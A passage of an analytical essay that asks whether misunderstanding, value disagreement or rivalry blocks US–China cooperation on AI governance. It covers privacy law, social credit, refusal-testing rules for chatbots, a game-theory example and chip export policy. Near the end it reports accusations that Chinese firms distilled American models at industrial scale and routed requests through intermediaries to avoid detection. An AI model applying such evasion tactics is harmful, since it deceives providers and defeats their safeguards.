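# Is mistrust or value disagreement the main barrier to cross-cultural cooperation on AI governance?

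## The case that misunderstanding feeds mistrust

AI governance, the laws, technical standards, institutions and informal norms through which societies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence, is mostly national. A European regulator can order a company to change a product it sells in Europe, and a Chinese ministry can ban an app in China, but neither can do much about systems built and run elsewhere. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, name cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and disinformation as areas where trouble in one country quickly reaches others. Xiao adds that suspicion could lead a government to mistake a malfunction in another country's AI system for a deliberate attack.

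In 2019 and 2020 relations between China and the United States were bad and getting worse. A trade war had begun in 2018. In May 2019 Washington put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List, restricting what American firms could sell to the company. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) still treats that listing as the symbol of an American campaign to contain China's high-technology industries. The Trump administration had also debated a full ban on student visas for Chinese nationals, according to Gabbott's 2023 magazine essay *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the State Department, described the contest with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". Meanwhile Western newspapers were reporting that the Chinese authorities used facial recognition to track the Uighurs, a mostly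 Muslim minority.

### A claim about proportions

Five scholars from Cambridge and Beijing thought the outlook for cooperation was better than this suggests (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). Their paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, is mainly about Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. By cross-cultural cooperation they mean groups from different cultures and nations working together so that AI benefits society. They do not ask for identical rules everywhere. They want cooperation partly for practical reasons, because researchers could share expertise and products such as self-driving cars have to work under many countries' rules. They also fear that without it, competing countries and companies will skimp on safety.

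The argument depends on distinguishing misunderstanding, mistrust and value disagreement. A misunderstanding is a false belief about what another country values, intends or does. Mistrust is the expectation that another party will break an agreement or use it against you, and it may be mistaken or well founded. A value disagreement is a difference over what is good or right that would remain even if both sides knew all the facts about each other. For example, an American official who believes that China has no privacy rules has a misunderstanding. If the official then reads the rules but still expects Beijing to ignore them whenever state security is at stake, that is mistrust. If the official thinks privacy should take priority in such cases and a Chinese counterpart thinks security should, they have a value disagreement.

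ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues call mistrust "one of the biggest barriers" to international cooperation on AI. They argue that misunderstandings fuel it "at least partly", a qualification they repeat in their summary for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Their central claim is that misunderstandings do more to undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, "than is often supposed".

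The authors claim that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust, relative to value disagreement, than people tend to think. They do not claim that misunderstanding is the main cause of mistrust, or that mistrust is the main barrier to cooperation. Suppose people tend to think the ratio of mistrust caused by misunderstanding to mistrust caused by value disagreement is one to ten, and it is really one to five. The claim would be true, but value disagreement would still cause five times as much mistrust as misunderstanding. Checking the claim would require estimates of both the real ratio and the ratio people have in mind, and the authors supply neither.

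The paper attributes mistrust between the USA and China to two sources: a history of political tension, and a perception, rooted in different philosophical traditions, that the two sides' values are irreconcilable. Misunderstanding bears mostly on the second. The ratio also doesn't show how large either *m* or *v* is relative to the political tension.

### The workshop and the surveys

Some of the evidence comes from a two-day workshop on cross-cultural trust that the authors convened in July 2019. Participants came from the universities of Cambridge, Bath, Hong Kong, Peking, Fudan and Keio, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China Center. They met under the Chatham House Rule, so their comments can be reported but not attributed. Several had attended or knew of workshops on the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese participants. They also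 described events where a key concern was "what should be done about China". Several Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to assume American life represents the whole of the West.

Apart from that last remark, these reports describe mistrust more than misunderstanding. An organiser who keeps Chinese colleagues out of a meeting may have false beliefs about them, or may not want them to hear the discussion. Outsiders cannot follow up the reports, because the rule keeps their sources anonymous. The list of institutions also includes no American university, although the authors single out mistrust between the USA and China.

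*Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015), edited by Alastair Iain Johnston and Mingming Shen for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, provides wider evidence from opinion research. According to a summary by Jiao, it contains four reports on polling from 2012. The pollsters interviewed 1,004 members of the American public and 2,597 of the Chinese public, plus several hundred members of each country's elite, as Mic reported in *This Study Shows What the Chinese Really Think Of America*. Only 15% of ordinary Americans and 12% of ordinary Chinese saw the other country as an enemy.

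The polling was eight years old when the 2020 paper appeared and did not concern AI. The Carnegie researchers found substantial gaps in how the two sides perceive each other's basic traits, but a gap does not show which side is wrong. They also traced Chinese mistrust of the outside world to schooling and media messaging, and warned that government-controlled education and propaganda may limit any outside effort to change Chinese beliefs about the United States. If so, governments produce some of the misunderstanding themselves, and the 2020 paper's remedies, such as translators and exchange students, can only partly correct it.

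*How America and China see each other*, a study in *The Pacific Review* of the decades since the Cold War, gives some support to both explanations. It found that perceptions went far beyond realities, which fits the misunderstanding view, but also that the two countries agreed little on key values and norms.

### Privacy and social credit

People often cite privacy as a value on which East and West differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that this claim is usually made in very broad terms and with little evidence. Europe and the United States themselves differ on privacy, in law and in concept, and Chinese observers who look only at America miss this. Western observers may have an outdated picture of China. In November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed data-privacy standards, after investigating 683 that year. In December another ministry listed 41 apps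 that had to make changes. Fu Ying, China's former vice foreign minister, pointed to further measures in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (2019), including new rules on children's data.

Later law supports half of this argument. In August 2021 China adopted its Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect that November. Companies now need consent or another listed legal ground to process personal data. People can demand to see, correct or delete the data a company holds on them, and fines for serious violations can reach 5% of annual turnover. Anyone who believed in 2019 that the Chinese government did not care what companies did with personal data was wrong. The United States still had no general federal privacy law when Gabbott wrote in 2023.

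The other half concerns the state. The 2021 law also applies to government bodies, but it lets them collect data without telling people when doing so would impede official duties, and it creates no regulator independent of the government. A country can protect people's data from companies without protecting it from officials, and much of the Western worry about China has been about officials. Both attitudes appear in the AI development plan that China's cabinet issued in July 2017. The Chinese original, State Council of China's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), calls for heavier penalties for violating personal privacy. It also welcomes AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", as translated in Creemers, Webster and colleagues' *Full Translation* (2017), as a means of maintaining social stability.

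The authors' second example is China's social credit system. Western politicians and journalists had presented it as Orwellian control, with one score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. The authors cite scholars who describe it as a set of separate schemes, in which financial institutions give out most of the scores and many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. Those scholars also note that blacklists and widespread surveillance exist in democracies.

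The paper's main correction, that China has no single citizen score, has held up. The draft national law on social credit that the Chinese government published in November 2022 covered records, lists and penalties, and did not include a universal score. The paper's own description was loose, though. The scores from financial firms, such as Ant Group's Sesame Credit, belonged to commercial schemes. The state relied mainly on blacklists, and a debtor who ignored a court judgment could be blocked from buying a plane ticket. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong, did run points schemes for residents. A Western critic who learns these facts has to drop the claim about a single score but may well still object to the blacklists. That dispute would be about values or the fairness of Chinese courts. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues allow for this when they write that there are likely to be genuine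 reasons for concern.

### One phrase in the 2017 plan

The best-known example is a translation problem. The 2017 plan set the goal that by 2030 China should become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, so a translator into English has to choose between "a" and "the". ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Creemers and colleagues, whose English version appeared on 1 August 2017, wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Later that year Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google, told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI", and that the Chinese government had said so.

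The authors have good support on the grammar. The State Council of China's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center", and Zhang's *China Daily* report from the same day, *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017), has "an innovation center". Fu insists that China did not mean "the" only centre. In the Chinese text of her remarks, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2019), she goes further and writes "one of" the world's innovation centres (之一). The plan's sentence does not contain those two characters, so "one of" is her interpretation. State media have not settled on an English version. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) has both "a major global" centre and "the world's major" one.

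It is unclear whether the translation caused the alarm. Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) came out on 22 July, ten days before the English version that the authors blame. On the same day, in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), a Chinese vice minister described the plan as a major step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology.

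The rest of the plan matters more than the article. In the same sentence, the State Council aimed for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels", and just below that, for China to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology". The plan opens with the wish to build a first-mover advantage, and its survey of the strategic situation discusses international competition before the economy. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party leadership that AI was a lever to "seize the initiative" in global technological competition (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). This evidence fits poorly with the 2020 paper's reading that the needs of China's economy and society were the main motive and that competitive superiority was not necessarily one.

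That reading has some support in the plan, which has long passages on ageing, health care and industrial upgrading. Even the translators who chose "the world's primary" rejected the alarmist interpretation. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Creemers called it an error to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination, while his co-author Elsa Kania found it clear that China aspires to lead the world in the next generation of AI. Readers who took an aim to lead for an aim to dominate did misunderstand the plan. But an American official with a perfect translation would still have learned that China meant to lead, and might have worried almost as much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues partly concede this when they call the change of wording "not substantial in one sense".

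A less famous example in the paper seems more telling. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. A mistake that large can shape budgets, and people can correct it without judging anyone's intentions. The example also fits the paper's point about language. Chinese researchers usually read English, but few Western researchers read Chinese, so errors about China can go uncorrected for longer.

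### What the design can support

The participants in the 2019 workshop had agreed to spend two days building trust, and several of the authors belonged to an initiative for joint research between Britain and China. Such people are well placed to notice misunderstandings, but less likely to meet the officials and executives who understand the other side well and distrust it anyway. The authors also chose their examples to illustrate a thesis. Privacy, social credit and the translation show that misunderstandings exist and that some were large, but not how much mistrust would remain if they were cleared up.

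One way to test this claim would be to give officials accurate accounts of Chinese privacy law or American export policy and measure whether they became more willing to accept an agreement. The paper reports no such test and does not compare its explanation with others. Mistrust could also cause misunderstanding. If organisers exclude Chinese researchers from meetings because they distrust them, the people who attend will learn less about China.

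Most of this does not undermine their practical advice, which is to translate key documents, set up exchanges for young researchers, run joint research projects, and hold conferences that move between continents. These measures are cheap, and correcting false beliefs would at least show where the real disagreements lie, whatever the balance between the two. Some participants in unofficial diplomacy have acted on a similar view. Since October 2019, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security, and Xiao and colleagues count three reports on AI terminology among the results.

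ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point to the overlap among AI principles published in different regions, but expect "deep and fundamental disagreements" to remain over the relationship between individual, society and state, and over how closely civil, private and military sectors should mix. For these, they argue separately that people can agree on rules without agreeing on values. They say a full discussion of power relations between states and companies is beyond the paper's scope, and they question how far academic alliances can constrain actors as dominant as the USA, China and their largest companies.

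By 2023 ÓhÉigeartaigh was putting more weight on interests. He told Gabbott that if there is a race, "it's between U.S. tech companies", and that he worried about people citing the need to stay ahead of China to justify moving faster than would be ideal. On this view, some people benefit from the misunderstanding and have little reason to want it corrected. Fu, whose reading of the 2017 plan ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had adopted, later wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that leading Chinese scientists and their international peers broadly agree on AI safety. She still thought few people could see much promise for cooperation while geopolitical tensions lasted.

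## The case that the values really differ

ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors expected some disagreements to remain even with better translation, especially about the relation between individual, society and state. Other writers think such disagreements explain most of the difficulty in cooperating. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes an American model for the digital economy based on trust in markets, a European one based on protecting rights and a Chinese one based on serving the state. If she is right, a European official who read Chinese perfectly and had lived in Beijing for years would still object to much of what the Chinese government wants from AI.

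### Rights, order and development

*Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, by the computer scientist Pascale Fung, compares the AI principles of a Chinese government expert committee with those of the European Union's expert group. Both lists include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but the European experts wrote requirements, such as that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee wrote aims, such as eliminating prejudice "as much as possible". Under fairness, the Europeans were concerned with discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese wanted to upgrade industries and narrow the gaps between regions. On privacy, the Europeans wanted to protect personal data from both companies and the state, and the Chinese only from companies.

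Fung attributes these differences to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family on one side and to the Enlightenment on the other. She thinks the two approaches could complement each other. That seems right for fairness, since Europe could add regional development to its idea of fairness without changing much else. It seems less likely for privacy, because a right to privacy that exempted the state would lose much of its purpose for Europeans.

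Chinese leaders defend their priorities openly. Xi Jinping wrote in December 2018 that a happy life for the people is the greatest human right, and Chinese government white papers rank the rights to subsistence and development first. On this view, a government earns its legitimacy by delivering order and rising incomes, and surveillance cameras that prevent crime count in its favour. Liberals reply that a government also needs consent, and that people keep some rights even where most people would be safer without them. Evidence about how much crime the cameras prevent cannot settle which test of legitimacy is right, so this is a value disagreement in the strict sense.

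*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of European, American and Chinese frameworks, draws a similar contrast between the EU and the United States, which tend to put individual rights first, and China, which gives more weight to societal interest and economic competitiveness. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international bodies had promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. The first complaint could apply to the EU as easily as to China.

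### What counting principles can show

The usual reply is that AI principles look much the same everywhere, but the best-known evidence for this can't show whether China shares them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents and counted the principles in them. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The researchers called this a global convergence. But they accepted only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and their table of issuers lists no Chinese organisation. The United States and Britain together supplied 34 documents, Japan four and South Korea one.

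*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) widened the search to 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. Eleven of the documents came from China and eight from Japan, and the team could use only those available in European languages. They found only small regional differences. In Asia, the principle of doing good and avoiding harm was among the top five, appearing in 74% of documents, and accountability came sixth with 70%.

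A count like this shows which topics the writers thought worth naming, but not what they meant, whom they wanted to bind, or what should happen when two principles conflict. Suppose one government lets public security override privacy and another does the reverse. Both mention privacy and security, so they would be counted as agreeing, even though they would decide differently whenever the two principles conflict.

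Jobin and colleagues recognised the problem and reported "substantive divergence" in how the documents interpreted and justified the principles. Some of the divergence fits the East–West story. Corrêa and colleagues read a 2018 Chinese white paper to mean that using people's data beyond what they had agreed to is compatible with privacy, whereas an Indian government paper called for citizens to be informed enough to give real consent. But they also compared the Chinese company Tencent's definition of transparency, which includes audits and an individual's right to know, with the accounting firm PwC's, which includes neither.

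*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) makes a stronger claim for agreement. Its data come from Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 frameworks. Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, helped create the database. Younas finds "deep ethical convergence" in it, but bases this on an "interpretive reading" of the project's keywords and gives no counts. Younas also accepts that fairness may mean equity in one tradition and social harmony in another. If so, the shared keyword is weak evidence that people in those traditions want the same thing.

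The most useful comparison of China and the United States is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). They read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, mostly government policies and company papers from 2023 or later. They sorted 430 passages by risk and by method of governance, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was strong on reliability and on telling users how a system works, and moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities such as helping someone build a chemical weapon. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap.

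The two countries agreed less about what to do, with weak overlap on legal liability, risk assessments, information disclosure and controls on data or computing power. This is roughly what we would expect if their values differed, though governments can also choose different rules because they have different courts and agencies.

The study may understate some differences and overstate others. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for common ground, and they graded the overlap by discussion, without formally measuring how often the coders agreed. But they left out China's Personal Information Protection Law, which may have made the gap on privacy look wider than it is. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. American values did not change when he rescinded it, so such a study at least partly measures the priorities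 of whoever is in office.

*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, August 2026) reports interviews with 14 experts in 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand and France. Many described privacy as something that belongs to a family or community, and fairness as access to the technology and a say in its design. One complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". The researchers asked participants to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invites cultural answers, and nobody in the sample worked in China, Japan or South Korea. Still, the interviews suggest that culture shapes what these words mean in many countries that no one regards as a barrier to AI governance. Kenya, for example, joined the United States, the EU and Japan in a network of AI safety institutes in 2024.

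### A chatbot asked for satire

Chinese, European and American officials have all endorsed AI that is safe, reliable and transparent. But if a user asks a chatbot for a poem mocking the country's leader and a fake video to go with it, what happens next depends on where the user lives.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines social stability. The measures do not mention satire, but a mocking poem about Xi could violate several of these rules. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers also test their models on at least 500 questions that should be refused,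 and a model must refuse 95% of them. In a second test, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. Companies have good reason to read the rules broadly. In May 2023 the Beijing authorities fined a comedy company more than 13 million yuan after a comedian's joke alluded to an army slogan.

The EU's AI Act does not require a chatbot to refuse the poem. Anyone who publishes the video must disclose that it is artificial, but if the work is evidently satirical, a notice that doesn't spoil it is enough. National laws have been stricter. Until 2018 Germany had a separate offence of insulting a foreign head of state, and in 2016 prosecutors investigated the comedian Jan Böhmermann over a poem about the Turkish president.

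In the United States the Constitution mainly restrains the government. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) that a public figure could not win damages for distress caused by an obvious parody. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but the order does not restrict what chatbots may tell the public.

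So in China a provider's duty to keep its system safe includes blocking the poem, while American judges would stop a government that demanded the same. These rules conflict less than they seem to, because the Chinese one binds the provider and the American one binds the government. No American or European law obliges a company to write satire, so a company could refuse such requests in China and grant them elsewhere without breaking any of these rules. Better information would not remove the disagreement, but governments can live with it as long as each applies its own rule at home.

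Differences in values are harder to manage when products cross borders or governments try to agree on what a safety test should contain. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it declined questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations concentrated more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that threaten national security. One Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A joint test for help with chemical weapons still looks feasible, since neither government would have to accept the other's views on political speech.

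### Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong

Japan and South Korea both have a long Confucian inheritance, so they would be closer to Beijing than to Washington if civilisation were the dividing line, as Kiron Skinner's remark about China implied. The argument over whether Asian and Western values differ is older than modern AI. In 1994 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, told *Foreign Affairs* that East Asian societies see the individual as part of a family and value order more than Americans do. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied in the same magazine that Asia had democratic traditions of its own.

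Japan and South Korea have worked mainly with Western governments on AI. As chair of the G7 in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October the group published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The principles rule out systems that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights. In May 2024 Japan brought together 49 countries and regions to support the process, including South Korea but not China. South Korea co-hosted an AI summit with Britain the same month. China did not join the governments' statement at the summit, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments.

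Japan and South Korea have chosen different domestic AI laws. Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and has no fines for companies. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, has fines, labelling rules and special duties for high-impact systems, which puts it closer to the EU's.

This is strong evidence against a simple cultural explanation, but it doesn't show that political systems explain the difference. Japan and South Korea are military allies of the United States and might cooperate with it on AI for that reason alone.

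Hong Kong provides a comparison without that complication. For decades its newspapers and broadcasters mocked the government freely. In 2020, the year Beijing imposed a national security law, the public broadcaster suspended its satirical programme *Headliner*. In May 2023 the newspaper *Ming Pao* dropped the cartoonist Zunzi after 40 years, following repeated criticism from officials. The change in political control explains this better than the city's culture, which can hardly have changed that much in three years.

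Fung's own history of Chinese thought fits this reading. Reformers in 1919 rejected Confucius in favour of "Mr. Science" and "Mr. Democracy", radicals attacked him again during the Cultural Revolution, and later Communist leaders revived his ideal of harmony. Because governments can discard this tradition and bring it back, it does not determine policy by itself. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong warned in 2020 that bad actors can use cultural difference as an excuse, for instance by claiming that their society does not value privacy.

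Political systems do not fully explain these differences either, because democracies also disagree with one another. South Korea bans deepfakes in election campaigns for the 90 days before a vote, a rule that American courts would probably reject. In February 2024, South Korea's regulator had platforms block a satirical video, spliced from real speeches, in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess to misrule. The United States and the EU also disagree about how much to regulate AI, as later summits showed.

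### What the public wants

If the dividing line is mostly political, Chinese citizens might want something different from what their government wants. Surveys on surveillance give this idea only limited support. In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States about facial recognition. Among about 6,500 respondents, acceptance was highest in China, where 67% accepted or welcomed the technology, and lowest in Germany, at 38%. The figure for the United States was 47% (Freie Universität Berlin, *The End of Anonymity?*).

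The 20-point gap between China and the United States is large, but a third of the Chinese respondents did not accept the technology, and almost half of the Americans did. Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance* reports that privacy was the common element behind approval or rejection in all four countries. Chinese respondents may also have been cautious about criticising state surveillance in a survey. Even those who answered sincerely see little open criticism of it in their own media, so the gap might shrink if they were better informed.

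Other surveys measure expectations more than values. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found East–West divides in attitudes to AI decision-making, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists China among the most optimistic countries. Someone who expects AI to do more good may still agree with a pessimist about what counts as good. High trust in the state also doesn't require a Confucian tradition or an authoritarian government. AI News reports from the same index that 76% of people in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim democracy, trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States.

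The best test of what people want from AI policy is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose from pairs of made-up proposals that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

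Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. This preference was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant, and in India, which is a democracy. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth because their countries are at an earlier stage of development. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States all preferred government control to company control.

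The countries divided differently on international rules. People in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred them to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. Neither culture nor political system would group China with the United States on this question. Lundgren and Tallberg point instead to their shared position as the dominant AI powers.

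## The case that rivalry is the real obstacle

If Lundgren and Tallberg are right, Americans and Chinese are less keen on international AI rules than most other people they surveyed because their countries lead in AI. This points to a third view, that the main obstacle is rivalry, a conflict of interests in which one side's gain in power is the other's loss. Two governments might understand each other well and even want the same things for their citizens, but still fail to cooperate because each fears falling behind. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors largely left power out of their 2020 paper.

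Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) put this fear near the centre of their explanation in *Global AI governance*. No world government exists to enforce agreements between states, so each state has to guess what the others intend. Roberts and colleagues think AI makes this worse, because governments see it as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate complained that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation.

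They also blame international institutions with overlapping mandates, and they accept that values matter. Every G20 member endorsed fairness in AI, for example, but China permits ethnic-recognition technology that the EU would not. They give examples of each barrier but don't measure which matters most. They suggest that because so few countries can build advanced AI, a deal between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to control the key risks.

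### Why understanding may not be enough

The theory behind this view is older than modern AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon begins by asking why rational governments sometimes fail to avoid war. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

One reason is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have an incentive to bluff. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders understood the warning but took little notice, because they expected Russia to talk tough whatever it planned to do. This weakens the case for translation as a way to build trust, because even an accurate translation can't make a statement credible if the speaker would have made it anyway.

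The other reason is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but neither can credibly promise to keep it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise to leave the other alone, even though neither has misunderstood the other. People often learn to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, but that doesn't work here because the first betrayal may be fatal.

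The problem gets worse when the two sides are negotiating over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Advanced chips pose a somewhat similar problem. China has often asked the United States to ease its chip controls as a condition for talking about AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). If Washington agreed, China would have more computing power in every later negotiation.

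### Two states and a choice

An invented example shows how the barriers differ. Two states each choose whether to restrain their most advanced AI projects or to race, and illustrative scores show how good each outcome is for a government. If both restrain, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose one government thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraint is worthwhile if 4*q* ≥ *q* + 2, so *q* has to be at least 2/3.

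Mistrust is the only barrier in this situation, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Both governments like mutual restraint best, but one that sees only a 50% chance of the other holding back will race. If that estimate rests on a misunderstanding, correcting it could be enough to bring about restraint. Fearon doubts that two states in a stag hunt would fail to cooperate for long if they could talk.

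Now suppose that each government fears the other's values, so that restraining alone and living under the rival's dominance is worth −6 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*q* − 6(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 6, and the threshold rises to 8/9. A deal is still possible, but a government that is 80% sure its rival will restrain will now race, when before it would have restrained too.

In the final case, the −6 returns to 0 and racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is now worth 3*q* + 2, and restraint would be worthwhile only if *q* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a government certain that its rival will show restraint does better by racing, since 5 is more than 4. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both showed restraint. This is a commitment problem, which more trust does not solve.

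| Payoffs | Chance of the other's restraint needed | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone 3, restraining alone 0 | 2/3 | Mistrust, mistaken or well founded |
| Racing alone 3, restraining alone −6 | 8/9 | Value disagreement, which makes mistrust costlier |
| Racing alone 5, restraining alone 0 | None is enough | Rivalry, as a commitment problem |

The example is much simpler than the real situation because its two states are equally strong and choose only once. ChinaTechNews cites an estimate that China has a seventh of America's computing power, and a country that is behind may see mutual restraint as a way to keep it there.

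### Chips and distillation

American chip policy looks most like the version in which racing alone has a payoff of 5. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The next month the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. In September 2026 Trump rejected a proposal to slow AI development, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

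American chip sales to China complicate this picture. In 2025 the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips, and it later allowed the company to sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take these sales as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to sell chips to its main rival. But David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China could help the United States win. The two countries would still be rivals, but the winner would gain less than control of the world.

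Values probably matter too. In the 1980s the United States had a trade dispute with Japan over chips, and in 1987 it put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics. But it did not try to cut off Japan, a democracy and an ally, from chipmaking technology. Rivalry over an industry can cause a bitter trade dispute by itself, but American officials seem willing to go much further when they also fear what the rival would do with its power.

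The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is closer to pure rivalry. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens, the chunks of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say firms routed requests through intermediaries to avoid detection, "likely with Chinese government awareness". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened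 to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

The American agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique, so the two governments disagree mainly about whether Chinese firms may use it to catch up.

China restricts exports too. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that firms need a licence to export. In October 2026 it proposed further controls on AI technology. The Chinese government seems to think it has AI worth keeping from others, which fits the rivalry view.

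China's stated aims fit that view less well. The government's AI+ Initiative is about spreading AI through the economy, and Transformer finds no mention in it of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. But the 2017 plan called for China to take a dominant position in AI, and ChinaTechNews describes Chinese labs as no less focused on superintelligence than American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that outsiders must infer Beijing's intentions largely from what it publishes. A government secretly racing would have good reason to publish a calm plan about economic growth.

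So I would expect the answer to depend on the subject of the negotiations.

Neither government gains much if terrorists use the other's AI to build a biological weapon, or if the other loses control of a model, so the barrier to cooperation on these risks is mostly mistrust. The commitment problem better explains the barrier to cooperation over who has the most powerful models or chips, at least for American policy.

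### Whether talk of a race creates one

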